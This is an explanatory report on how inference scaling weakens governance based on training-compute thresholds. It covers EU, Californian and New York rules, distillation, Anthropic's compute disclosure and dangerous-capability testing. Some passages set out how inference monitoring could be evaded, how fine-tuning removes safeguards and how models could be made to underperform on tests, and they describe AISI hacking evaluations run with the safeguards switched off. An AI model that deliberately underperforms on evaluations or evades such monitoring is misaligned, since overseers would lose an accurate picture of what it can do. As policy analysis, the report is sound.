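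Ord is mainly concerned with the cost of new capabilities, whereas Epoch AI's figures track the cost of existing ones, so both can be right. The best available answers can stay expensive while any given level of quality becomes cheap. Suppose the next level of capability costs ten times as much as the current one at today's efficiency, and costs fall by a factor of five to ten over a year. Users would then pay one to two times today's price for the new level, and a tenth to a fifth of today's price for the old one.

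The fall may be slower outside benchmarks. Epoch AI notes that distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle. There may also be a size below which no model can have strong general abilities.

### Scores and their budgets

A reasoning model's score depends on how many tokens and attempts it is allowed, so each published score applies to one budget, and even well-known measures use different budgets. Epoch AI's ECI data include GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with up to 64,000 tokens of thinking. Epoch AI compared these data with METR's time-horizon data, for which METR had run GPT-5 at medium and Claude with 16,000 tokens. METR also limits the tokens and time for each attempt, and checks afterwards whether the model had enough tokens.

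The number of attempts allowed per problem can change which model ranks higher. Cheng and colleagues compared models before and after RL training on mathematics. On mathematics benchmarks, the trained model usually solved more problems with one attempt, but the original solved more when each had 1,024. The opposite happened with Google's Gemma 3 on a puzzle called BoxNet, where the original did better with one attempt and the trained version did better with 1,024.

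The first kind of reversal can happen when training makes a model more reliable on some problems but unable to solve others. Suppose the original model has a 5 percent chance of solving each of 100 problems, while the trained model has an 80 percent chance on 60 of them and no chance on the rest. With one attempt per problem, the original solves about 5 and the trained model about 48. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the original solves all 100 and the trained model solves 60. The comparison over 1,024 attempts assumes that someone can recognize a correct answer. In a sample of questions, Cheng and colleagues found that one trained model used an average of 2.7 different methods per question, compared with 3.2 for the original, so RL had made it concentrate on fewer approaches. But about 13 percent of its answers used a method that did not appear in any of the original's 16 answers to the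 same question.

Small differences between leading models deserve similar caution. Lee gives ECI scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. In the 2025 data, o3-pro, a version of OpenAI's o3 that thinks for longer, scored two points above o3. The uncertainty ranges for o3 and o3-pro overlap, but a two-point gap could plausibly come from a difference in how long the models think.

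Tests for dangerous capabilities have the same problem. Suppose an evaluator treats a model as dangerous if it can complete half of a set of hacking tasks, and the model completes 35 percent within the test's budget. If its score rises by 30 points for each tenfold increase in inference, as o1's did on AIME, about three times more compute would take it to 50 percent. With costs falling 5- to 10-fold a year, that much compute would fit within the original budget in six to nine months. An evaluator should therefore test well beyond what an attacker would spend today, and publish results for several budgets.

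Results at several budgets can also show whether a model uses extra compute well. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) proposes a baseline for tasks on which each attempt receives a score. If one attempt competes against the best of ten others by the same model, each of the 11 is equally likely to be the best, so the group of ten wins with odds of ten to one, which corresponds to 400 Elo points. This holds for any such task if the attempts are independent and ties are rare. If an agent gains less than 400 points when it works with ten times as many tokens, its user would do better to start it ten times from scratch and keep the best result.

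## 2025 to 2026: What inference scaling does to governance based on training compute

A training compute threshold classifies a model before anyone uses it. If users can make the model much more capable by letting it compute for longer, its training compute no longer determines what it can do. In February 2025, Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, examined the consequences in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, which he revised that October. In the first version, he warned that inference scaling could "derail" governance based on training compute. By October, he thought it would complicate such governance but no longer saw it as a reason to abandon thresholds.

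### Ord's argument

The argument against thresholds has four steps:

1. Regulators use training compute because it has predicted capability well enough to single out a few models and leave the rest alone.
2. Growth in pretraining has slowed since GPT-4, and developers have learned to get better answers from more inference.
3. Inference can replace training to some extent. Ord's rule of thumb is that a tenfold increase in inference is worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pretraining.
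4. A model trained below a threshold can therefore perform like one trained above it.

The second step matters less than it seems. Even if pretraining growth resumes, a model below the threshold could still gain from extra inference.

Ord separates inference at deployment from inference during training. Extra computation at deployment is paid for on every task and does not count towards the model's training compute. During training, a developer uses long computations to produce better training data. That computation does count, and the resulting model gives better answers at no extra cost per answer. Only inference at deployment therefore makes a model more capable without bringing it closer to a training-compute threshold. The problem with inference during training is that outsiders may not know how capable a company's internal models are.

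A regulator could try adding deployment inference to the FLOP count. Ord objects that thresholds are meant to regulate "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects". The same model would then be above the threshold for one user and below it for another.

### From 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP

In Ord's main example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP uses 10,000 times more inference and performs like a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. By his rule of thumb, four tenfold increases in inference are worth 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 tenfold increases in training. The model would then perform like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is slightly below the 10²⁷ in his example but well above thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶.

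The MIRI analysis of reasoning models, which Fernando Ruiloba Portilla wrote for a fellowship in August 2026, gives a second estimate. He states a rate of 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference compute for each order of magnitude of training compute, but his token counts give 1.2. The table applies each rate to Ord's example.

| Rate | Extra inference to replace 10 times more training | Extra inference to replace 1,000 times more training |
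|---|---|---|
| Ord's rule of thumb | 27 times | 19,000 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla, as stated | 25 times | 16,000 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla, from his token counts | 14 times | 3,000 times |

Ord's 10,000 lies within this range. The increase is also smaller in FLOP than in tokens. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model trained with a thousandth of a larger model's compute has about 1/32 of its parameters. If the smaller model writes 3,000 times as many tokens, it uses about 94 times as many FLOP.

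The rates are rough because Ruiloba Portilla sorted models into bands of training compute that each span about a factor of three. Two models from bands a factor of ten apart could differ in training compute by anything from 3 to 30 times. But he and Ord largely agree on the exchange rate, and disagree about whether it holds over a thousandfold range of training compute.

The older evidence for such a range is limited. In the estimates by Villalobos and Atkinson, only repeated sampling with a checker that uses little compute covered it, and this required a million times more inference. Ord points out that OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, but these are different models, and o3 had better training. ARC Prize tested o3 itself at two compute settings, which differed by a factor of 172.

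### Whether the returns stop first

Ruiloba Portilla used published results on four benchmarks, mostly in science and mathematics. He grouped the runs by how many tokens the models used and averaged the ten best scores in each group. In every half-year period he examined, each additional token helped less than the one before, and scores stopped rising past some point. He concludes that a model's training compute limits how much it can gain from inference.

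Diminishing returns are compatible with Ord's rule, which implies that the ninth million tokens add less than the second. A plateau would contradict the rule, but these data are poor evidence of one. Each group contains different models, so the longest answers may score low only because the wordiest models are weaker. The number of tokens at which scores peaked has also generally grown over time. And the analysis leaves out repeated sampling, the one method that Villalobos and Atkinson thought could replace so much training.

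Tests that follow a single model as its token budget grows are more informative. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs one called The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, kept pace with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. AISI found that, with the same token limit, Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and the newer Claude Mythos Preview completed 22. On this task at least, a weaker model could not catch up just by using more tokens.

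Ruiloba Portilla also found that models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models give a cleaner comparison, because OpenAI released them together and trained the larger one with nine times as much compute. The larger model scored higher throughout. It also gained about five times as much from extra tokens as the smaller one on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which tests tool use.

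These results support using training compute to find the most capable models. They give less support for using it to find every model capable of a particular dangerous task, because a second-best model may be good enough. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make this point in reply to the objection that the base model still limits what inference can achieve. They accept that the best results may still come from the best models, but argue that more people will have access to dangerous capabilities as weaker models improve. In one of their examples, a model with 4 billion parameters matched OpenAI's o3-mini by repeatedly combining its own answers.

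DeepSeek's R1 is the best-known model to have performed this well with training compute below a threshold. *The Inference Gap* (Caparelli Piochi, ICML 2026) puts that compute at 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the EU threshold, and notes that R1 matched the results OpenAI had reported for o1. Long answers only partly explain R1's performance. DeepSeek had also pretrained the model efficiently and used RL to teach it to reason, so R1 would have weakened the link between training compute and capability even if its answers had been shorter.

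### When many people use the model

Ord's other predictions mostly concern models in wide use, for which the cost of inference matters a great deal. After training a model, a developer can use the same chips to run many copies of it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has estimated that there could be millions of copies. Ord reasons that if each task takes 100 times more inference, the developer can handle only 1 percent as many tasks as it could with an equally capable model whose ability came from pretraining.

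This exaggerates the drop. By Ord's rule, 100 times more inference compute replaces 25 times more training compute. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model trained with 25 times more compute has five times as many parameters, so each token it generates needs five times as much compute. The developer could therefore handle about 5 percent as many tasks as with the larger model, which is still a large reduction.

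The first systems to match human workers could also be expensive to run. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ord supposed that such a system would need 10,000 times more pretraining than GPT-4. If developers reached the same level through inference instead, the system might cost $10,000 an hour to run rather than $1. His rule of thumb gives about a 5,000-fold difference once the larger model's running costs are included, so his figure is reasonable.

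At $10,000 an hour, few companies would replace staff with such a system, but safety researchers could study it and governments could see it demonstrated before it affected the economy. This period might be short. The interviewer suggested that prices might fall roughly tenfold a year, which would cut the cost to $10 an hour after three years. Ruiloba Portilla cites an Epoch AI estimate of 9- to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. At the median rate, the system would cost $4 an hour after two years. Ord cautions that prices will stop falling at some point, and nobody knows where.

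Higher running costs would also change the industry. AI companies have so far resembled software companies, which spend heavily on development and little on each additional customer. If most of the cost moves to inference, smaller companies may find it easier to compete, and richer customers will be able to buy better answers. OpenAI was already charging ten times its usual subscription price for the versions of its models that used the most inference.

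Large data centres would matter less, because chips that answer separate questions do not need to be in the same place. A government could learn less about new models by watching the biggest sites, and it would have less leverage from approving the power plants those sites need. Ord expects export controls to become less effective too, since more companies could supply the computation. That seems doubtful for widely used models, because serving millions of people takes a huge number of chips wherever they are, and a country short of chips would still have to limit use.

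### When a few answers are enough

Cost is much less of an obstacle for someone who needs a model to do one important thing. Suppose a model has 290 billion parameters and took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and a user has it generate a billion tokens, a million times as many as in a normal thousand-token answer. This would take about 5.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.006 percent of the training compute, and cost about $400 at the rental price that Heim and Koessler assumed for training. Inference usually uses chips less efficiently, but an ordinary criminal could afford even ten times as much.

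AISI's hardest hacking test, Zero Energy, shows how cheap such a task can be in practice. It is a simulated company network with strong security and, unlike AISI's earlier tests, no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every run they completed. The figures come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

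| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error made the test easier than intended, so a real attack would be harder. Still, both successful models cost around $10 an hour, far less than a skilled human hacker. The first models capable of this kind of work were never too expensive to use. The result does not show that extra inference can make up for a weaker model, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

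The value of model weights to a thief also depends on whether the thief wants to use the model widely or for a few tasks. Ord first argued that inference scaling makes stealing weights less attractive, because the thief would still have to pay to run the model. In the interview he called this "bring your own compute". His October version adds an exception. A thief who wants help with a few tasks, such as obtaining a biological weapon, would pay little for inference, and more models would be good enough to be worth stealing.

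Inference scaling also affects open-weight models, which anyone can download. Ord expected them to become somewhat less important, both as a benefit and as a danger, because their users would have to supply the inference. Goemans and colleagues worry that extra inference will instead bring open-weight models closer to the best closed ones. A criminal could then use an open-weight model rather than trick a closed one into ignoring its safeguards.

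So far, inference costs have not made open-weight models irrelevant to hacking. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months on its tests, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025. A 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, but V4-Pro got less far through The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older and weaker Anthropic model. Ability, rather than cost, limited these open-weight models. The gap may also have narrowed for reasons other than inference, such as better training.

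### Models that stay inside the company

If developers use most of the extra inference during training, their best models may improve without anyone outside the company noticing. Ord points out that this computation would count towards the EU threshold, but the duties he considers begin only when a company puts the model on the market. A company could keep the model for its own research, or use a million times the usual inference on a problem it cares about. He therefore suggests requiring companies to disclose what their internal models can do and how they plan to improve them.

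The loop in which a model trains on its own amplified answers would make this more urgent, because capabilities could rise quickly between public releases. Ruiloba Portilla considers the loop a more serious challenge to thresholds than inference at deployment, although his evidence is indirect. Models have been shrinking by half relative to the Chinchilla optimum about every 15 months. By his median estimate, the cost of reaching a given score on a broad set of benchmarks has fallen 73-fold a year. Other ways of averaging his data give figures from 27-fold to 32,000-fold. Both trends make it cheaper to generate training data, but companies also have a commercial reason to build models that are cheap to run, so neither trend shows that any company is using the loop.

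### Lower thresholds and larger test budgets

Ord suggests adding a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models whose post-training prepares them to use a lot of inference. This would cover models like R1, but he admits it would make a simple rule less clear. To allow for 10,000 times more inference, a regulator using his rule of thumb would have to divide a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by about 630, lowering it to 1.6 × 10²² FLOP. That much training compute costs about $11,000 at Heim and Koessler's prices, so the threshold would be unworkable because it would cover a vast number of harmless models.

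Regulators could instead rely more on capability tests with large inference budgets. Goemans and colleagues recommend asking what someone with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, since the absolute limit of a model's capabilities is increasingly hard to find. AISI's tests on The Last Ones come close to this, because they record progress at every token budget up to 100 million. Ten runs with Claude Opus cost about $850, so ten runs a thousand times larger would cost about $850,000. A hostile government could easily afford that, but an evaluator could not spend it on every model and every danger.

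Evaluators will therefore have to extrapolate from smaller budgets. Goemans and colleagues think forecasting is especially promising for inference, where researchers have begun to find scaling laws, and less so for gains from new tools and software built around a model. They also want developers to watch public benchmarks and code repositories after release, and to retest a model when someone finds a better way to use it. These checks are most useful for closed models, because the developer can still restrict access after finding a new danger.

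### The reforms in The Inference Gap

Caparelli Piochi identifies three gaps in current governance and proposes a reform for each.

| Gap | Proposed reform | How to check compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Extra inference lets a model below the training threshold match leading models | Developers declare the largest reasoning budget that users can set for one call to the model | Signed technical specifications and audit logs |
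| Tests at a fixed budget miss what the model can do with a larger one | Evaluators test for dangerous capabilities at the largest budget available after release | Benchmarks at several budgets, up to that maximum |
| Auditors cannot see a model's reasoning, or cannot trust it as an account of how the model reached its answer | Companies log the full reasoning in high-risk uses and show it to auditors on request | Disclosure of hidden reasoning and of training methods that make written reasoning less reliable |

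Testing at several budgets is the strongest of these, since evaluators can already do it. Declaring a budget per call is weaker, because a user can make more calls. Caparelli Piochi notes that an AI agent may make hundreds of calls during a single task, so a limit on each call is a poor measure of the total. A budget for a whole task would be more useful, but a provider may not know which calls belong to the same task.

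Open-weight models are a bigger problem. Caparelli Piochi would have their developers state the inference budget in the model's documentation, but anyone who downloads the model can ignore that budget. R1, the paper's main example of a model that escapes the threshold, is open-weight. The reforms also do not cover distillation, which can make a small model more capable without any extra inference.

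The paper argues that none of the reforms depends on a research breakthrough. This is true of the first two. But logged reasoning helps an auditor only if it reflects how the model reached its answer, and Caparelli Piochi acknowledges that researchers do not yet know how to guarantee that it does.

### Points of control at deployment

What an overseer can do about inference depends mainly on whose computers run the model.

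| Where the model runs | What the provider can see | What the provider can do |
|---|---|---|
| On the developer's own service | Every request and the full reasoning | Limit inference, close accounts or withdraw the model |
| On a cloud company's service for open-weight models | Requests, within privacy rules and contracts | Limit inference or suspend the customer |
| On chips that the user rents | The customer's identity and use of chips, but usually not the content | End the rental |
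| On the user's own chips | Nothing | Nothing |

Cloud companies could verify their customers' identities, as Sastry and colleagues proposed for training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) explains why this is harder for inference. Large training runs involve a few identifiable customers who rent many chips for a long time, whereas inference consists of huge numbers of small requests, many generated by other programs. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes much more on privacy than monitoring a training run.

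Providers could look for unusual amounts of computation instead. Ord doubts that a regulator adding up total compute would notice someone using a million times the normal inference on one question, because it would look like a million ordinary questions. The customer's provider might notice, since it charges for every token. But a typical successful attack on Zero Energy cost only about $11 an hour, which would not stand out from ordinary programming work. Goemans and colleagues are unsure whether misuse would require enough inference to look exceptional.

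They think a combination of signals would work better. Software could scan requests for signs of misuse and keep detailed records only of high-confidence matches. A match combined with a sudden rise in inference could justify a closer look, unless the customer was known to do legitimate work of that kind. Where customers rent chips and run models themselves, inspecting content might require advances in confidential computing, which protects data during processing. Goemans and colleagues doubt that monitoring on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable.

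Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference and found that companies already use the underlying technology for 15 of them. The ratings are one researcher's judgment, although a second rater checked seven and gave five of them the same rating. They measure whether the technology exists more than whether it would stop a determined opponent. The technology works when the company running the model cooperates and the user has limited skill. Someone who can fine-tune a model can remove its built-in safeguards, and Ansari considers none of the 20 methods adequate against a technically capable state that runs the model itself.

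## 2025 to 2026: What compute rules count and which models they reach

Governments still use training compute as the main test of which AI models to regulate. The European Union's threshold for its stricter duties is 10²⁵ FLOP, while California and New York use 10²⁶. A model's total depends partly on which computation the law counts. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so some of the world's most capable models may fall outside the two state laws.

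### How the current laws count

The EU's AI Act sets only the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, but guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025 added a lower one. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Its developer has to meet the Act's documentation and copyright duties, and the safety duties begin at 10²⁵. Training compute includes pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Developers can estimate it from the number of chips and how long they ran, or from the model's design, as in the formula 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

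*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) explains that the Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold through a delegated act, without a new law. The threshold was still 10²⁵ when Caparelli Piochi compared it with R1's training compute in 2026.

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third as much compute as the original training did. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took about 2 percent as much compute as pretraining, so another company could do the same to an open-weight model without taking on those duties. Pistillo and Villalobos suggested a threshold of 15 percent, because in the evidence they reviewed, fine-tuning clearly improved general performance only above about 14 percent. Reasoning training like R1-Zero's has since made even 15 percent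 look too high.

Inference by users does not count towards either EU threshold. The EU deals with it in a Code of Practice, also from July 2025, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. When signatories test a model for systemic risks, they must try to bring out its full abilities, for example by adjusting its test-time compute and tools. But this requirement covers only models already classed as posing systemic risk, so a smaller model that becomes dangerous with more inference may never be tested this way.

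California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The definition does not mention synthetic data. Under the wording published by the California Department of Technology, a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, that much compute on the model, so a company that lightly fine-tunes another developer's frontier model is not covered.

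SB 53 also has a revenue test. Frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a detailed report on each new frontier model. Smaller ones must publish only a high-level report. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the law sets no particular safety standard and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage these risks.

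New York's RAISE Act also sets its compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. Like SB 53, it applies only to developers, and it requires them to report incidents within 72 hours, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state with a law on frontier AI.

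The United States has had no federal threshold since President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that two bills in Congress, the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, were still proposals in late November 2026.

### What a simple total misses

A total compute count gives every FLOP the same weight, although some improve a model much more than others. Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy team compare GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably built from GPT-4o using less than 10 percent extra compute. GPT-4o scored 48 percent on GPQA Diamond and 50 percent on the hardest MATH problems, while o1 scored 77 and 95 percent, partly because it wrote longer answers. The two groups estimate that the same extra compute, if used for more pretraining, would have made almost no difference.

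Counting all training FLOP equally can put the weaker of two models above a threshold. Suppose one developer spends 9.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP on pretraining and 0.8 × 10²⁴ on reasoning training, while another spends 10.5 × 10²⁴ on pretraining alone. The first model is probably much better at mathematics, but only the second exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. A regulator could give reasoning training more weight, but nobody knows how much, and the right weight would change with the quality of the base model.

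The total may leave out the computation used to build reward models and training environments. To train a reward model, a laboratory may generate and score millions of answers, and the quality of that reward model helps determine what the main model learns. OpenAI's researchers partly credited a "universal verifier" for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. For Kimi K2, Moonshot used models to create training environments, with tools, tasks and marking schemes. Even if a rule includes synthetic data, the people writing it have to decide whether reward models and training environments count as data.

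The total also leaves out tools, as Hooker objected. Claude Code, for example, makes a Claude model a far better coding assistant by giving it access to files, databases and other programs.

Epoch AI points out that if pretraining had merely become more efficient, governments could keep up by lowering their thresholds from time to time. A change in the mix of methods is harder to adjust for, because the same total compute can then correspond to very different levels of capability.

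### A distilled model with and without its teacher

Distillation causes the largest differences between ways of counting compute. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the training compute.

Suppose a teacher model has 500 billion parameters and was trained on 40 trillion tokens. It then writes 10 trillion tokens of text, and a student model with 20 billion parameters trains on that text.

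| Computation | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 6 × (2 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Generating the teacher's text | 2 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Training the teacher | 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |

The compute used to train the student is well below the EU's safety threshold. Adding the compute used to generate the teacher's text, as the Commission's guidelines do, brings the total just above it. The total would exceed 10²⁶ only under a rule that also counted the teacher's training. SB 53 doesn't list either the text generation or the teacher's training.

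Counting the teacher's training compute in full would instead overstate what small students can do. A student with 100 million parameters would be assigned the same 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, although it is far too small to learn most of the teacher's abilities. A company that buys its training text from another developer's service also can't know how much compute the teacher used, because developers usually keep that secret.

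To avoid this problem, Pistillo and Villalobos propose that regulators assume distillation saves up to about ten times the compute, and adjust for it. The student's training would then count as 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the total that includes the generated text. But the saving depends on the teacher and on how the student learns from it, and Pistillo and Villalobos say the experiments behind their estimates were not designed to measure it.

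New York's legislature tried another solution in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025. That version also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed, training the student would cost about $0.8 million and generating its training text about $7 million, so even this rule would cover the student only if the cost of generating the text counts toward the threshold.

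### Forecasts of how many models cross the lines

At the end of 2024, about 20 models appeared to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, and no known model exceeded 10²⁶. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 notable models above 10²⁶ by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶.

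Both forecasts extrapolate from growth in training compute. Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, fits that trend. Anthropic's models apparently don't.

### Anthropic's disclosure

The disclosure comes from two statements published on 4 December 2026. One is in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, an article on Anthropic's website by Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, who led the 2020 scaling-law study. The other is a post on X by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who co-wrote that study. McCandlish wrote that "most of the Claude models we released this year" were below 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that had advanced the frontier. According to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning.

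The clarification matters for SB 53, which counts both. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 are probably not frontier models under Californian law, so Anthropic would not have to publish the reports that the law requires for larger models. Anthropic may still be a frontier developer, because some of its models may be exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN's post, thinks that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models, could have exceeded 10²⁶. New York's threshold is the same, so its law probably does not cover most of the same models.

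IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports McCandlish as saying that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs, which the EU uses, would bring more Claude models under regulation. This implies that several were trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOPs, and the EU would presume that these pose systemic risk. Their compute totals under EU rules could also be higher than Anthropic's figures, since the reported statements do not say whether the company counted synthetic data.

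Anthropic gave only an upper limit, with no figure for any particular model, and outsiders cannot check it. The limit does show how unreliable outside estimates can be. Nesov had guessed that training for the Opus 4 models started with a run of about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. He now suggests 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which comes to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a quarter of his earlier guess.

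McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expected progress to speed up as AI does more of the research. He also said that an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, fell outside regulation because the rules relied on the 10²⁶ threshold. Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10²⁵ for large developers. Anthropic expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most competitors because it believes it trains models more efficiently.

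According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan went further and argued that a developer might stay at the frontier indefinitely without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in any one training run. The developer would still need enormous compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. If he is right, compute could remain a binding constraint on AI research even though the size of the final run is a poor indicator of the result.

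### Lower and moving thresholds

A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would cover a model like the one Nesov describes, but perhaps not for long. Epoch AI's best guess is that training becomes ten times more efficient each year. At that rate, a developer could match the model with less than 10²⁵ FLOP after about ten months. At a threefold gain each year, it would take almost two years. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes, but the legislature has to pass them.

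A threshold could instead follow the largest training run. Kumar and Manning considered a rule that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest run, and expected it to cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year. Such a rule would be easy to administer, but one inefficient run could weaken it. With Grok 4 as the largest run, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, low enough to cover Opus 4 by Nesov's estimate. If another company then trained a model with 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold would rise to 10²⁶ FLOP, and equally capable successors to Opus could fall below it.

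An early draft of SB 1047, the California bill that preceded SB 53 and that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, also covered models below its compute threshold if they were likely to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. This would have accounted for improvements in algorithms, and the most capable Claude models would almost certainly have been covered. But no known model had used 10²⁶ operations in 2024, so regulators would have had nothing to compare new models with. The legislature removed the clause before passing the bill.

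### MIRI's proposed limits

MIRI proposes much lower limits for a different purpose. It wants an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence until developers can proceed safely. The last column shows how long 1,000 H100 chips running at 30 percent of their full speed would take to reach each limit.

| Limit | Effect | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Larger training runs need declaration, approval and oversight | 9 hours |
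| 10²³ FLOP | Larger post-training runs are prohibited | 4 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | All larger training runs are prohibited | 39 days |

A separate limit on post-training deals with the problem of unequal returns, because a developer can no longer hide a large amount of reinforcement learning inside a much larger total. In the case of R1, the agreement would have prohibited pretraining the base model, which took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but that model already exists and anyone can download it. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took at most about 6 × 10²² FLOP, so it would have needed approval but fallen below the post-training limit.

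Distillation could stay under all three limits. DeepSeek improved a 32-billion-parameter model by training it on a dataset that included about 4 billion tokens of R1's reasoning. One pass over those tokens takes 6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10⁹), or about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a tenth of the lowest limit. An agreement would need another way to stop people from distilling existing strong models.

Anthropic's disclosure is also relevant to how long such an agreement could last. backslashN worries that clusters too small to be monitored may soon be enough to train dangerous models. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. In his example, training Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and newer methods would cut that to 10²⁶, still 100 times MIRI's strictest limit. If efficiency kept improving tenfold a year, that margin would be gone in two years. An agreement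 that halted most AI research would slow the improvement, but secret projects might continue it.

### Capability tests

Tests can detect a dangerous ability whether it came from pretraining, distillation or tools. California is moving towards using such tests. A 2025 expert report for the state argued that fixed thresholds are both too narrow and too broad, according to the law firm Farella Braun + Martel. They could miss a small model that helps people write malware, yet cover a large one that companies use only to analyse their own data.

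In November 2026, a second report recommended baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It also recommended letting the state order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to develop more powerful AI. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes these recommendations, most of which would need new legislation. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will start working on them with the legislature in January.

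Testing during development would also reach the internal models that concern Ord. But the results depend on the developer's cooperation. A developer could make a model underperform on purpose, give evaluators a weaker version, or leave out a tool that customers will have. Thorough tests are expensive, so a compute threshold could still serve as a first filter, provided regulators can also order tests of models below it.

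### Rules for companies

A law could instead apply to a company as a whole. SB 53 does this only in part, because its revenue test applies only to companies that have also passed the compute test. A company with billions of dollars in revenue has no duties as a frontier developer if it keeps every model below 10²⁶ operations. A revenue test alone would cover that company regardless of how efficiently it trained its models.

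Revenue is easy to audit, and counting affiliates' revenue makes it harder for a company to avoid the law by splitting up. But a company may train its first powerful model years before it has revenue. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $70 million in compute, which a start-up could pay from investors' money before it sold anything. *California SB 53* (2025) might miss such companies, and it includes the legislature's finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may need further legislation in future.

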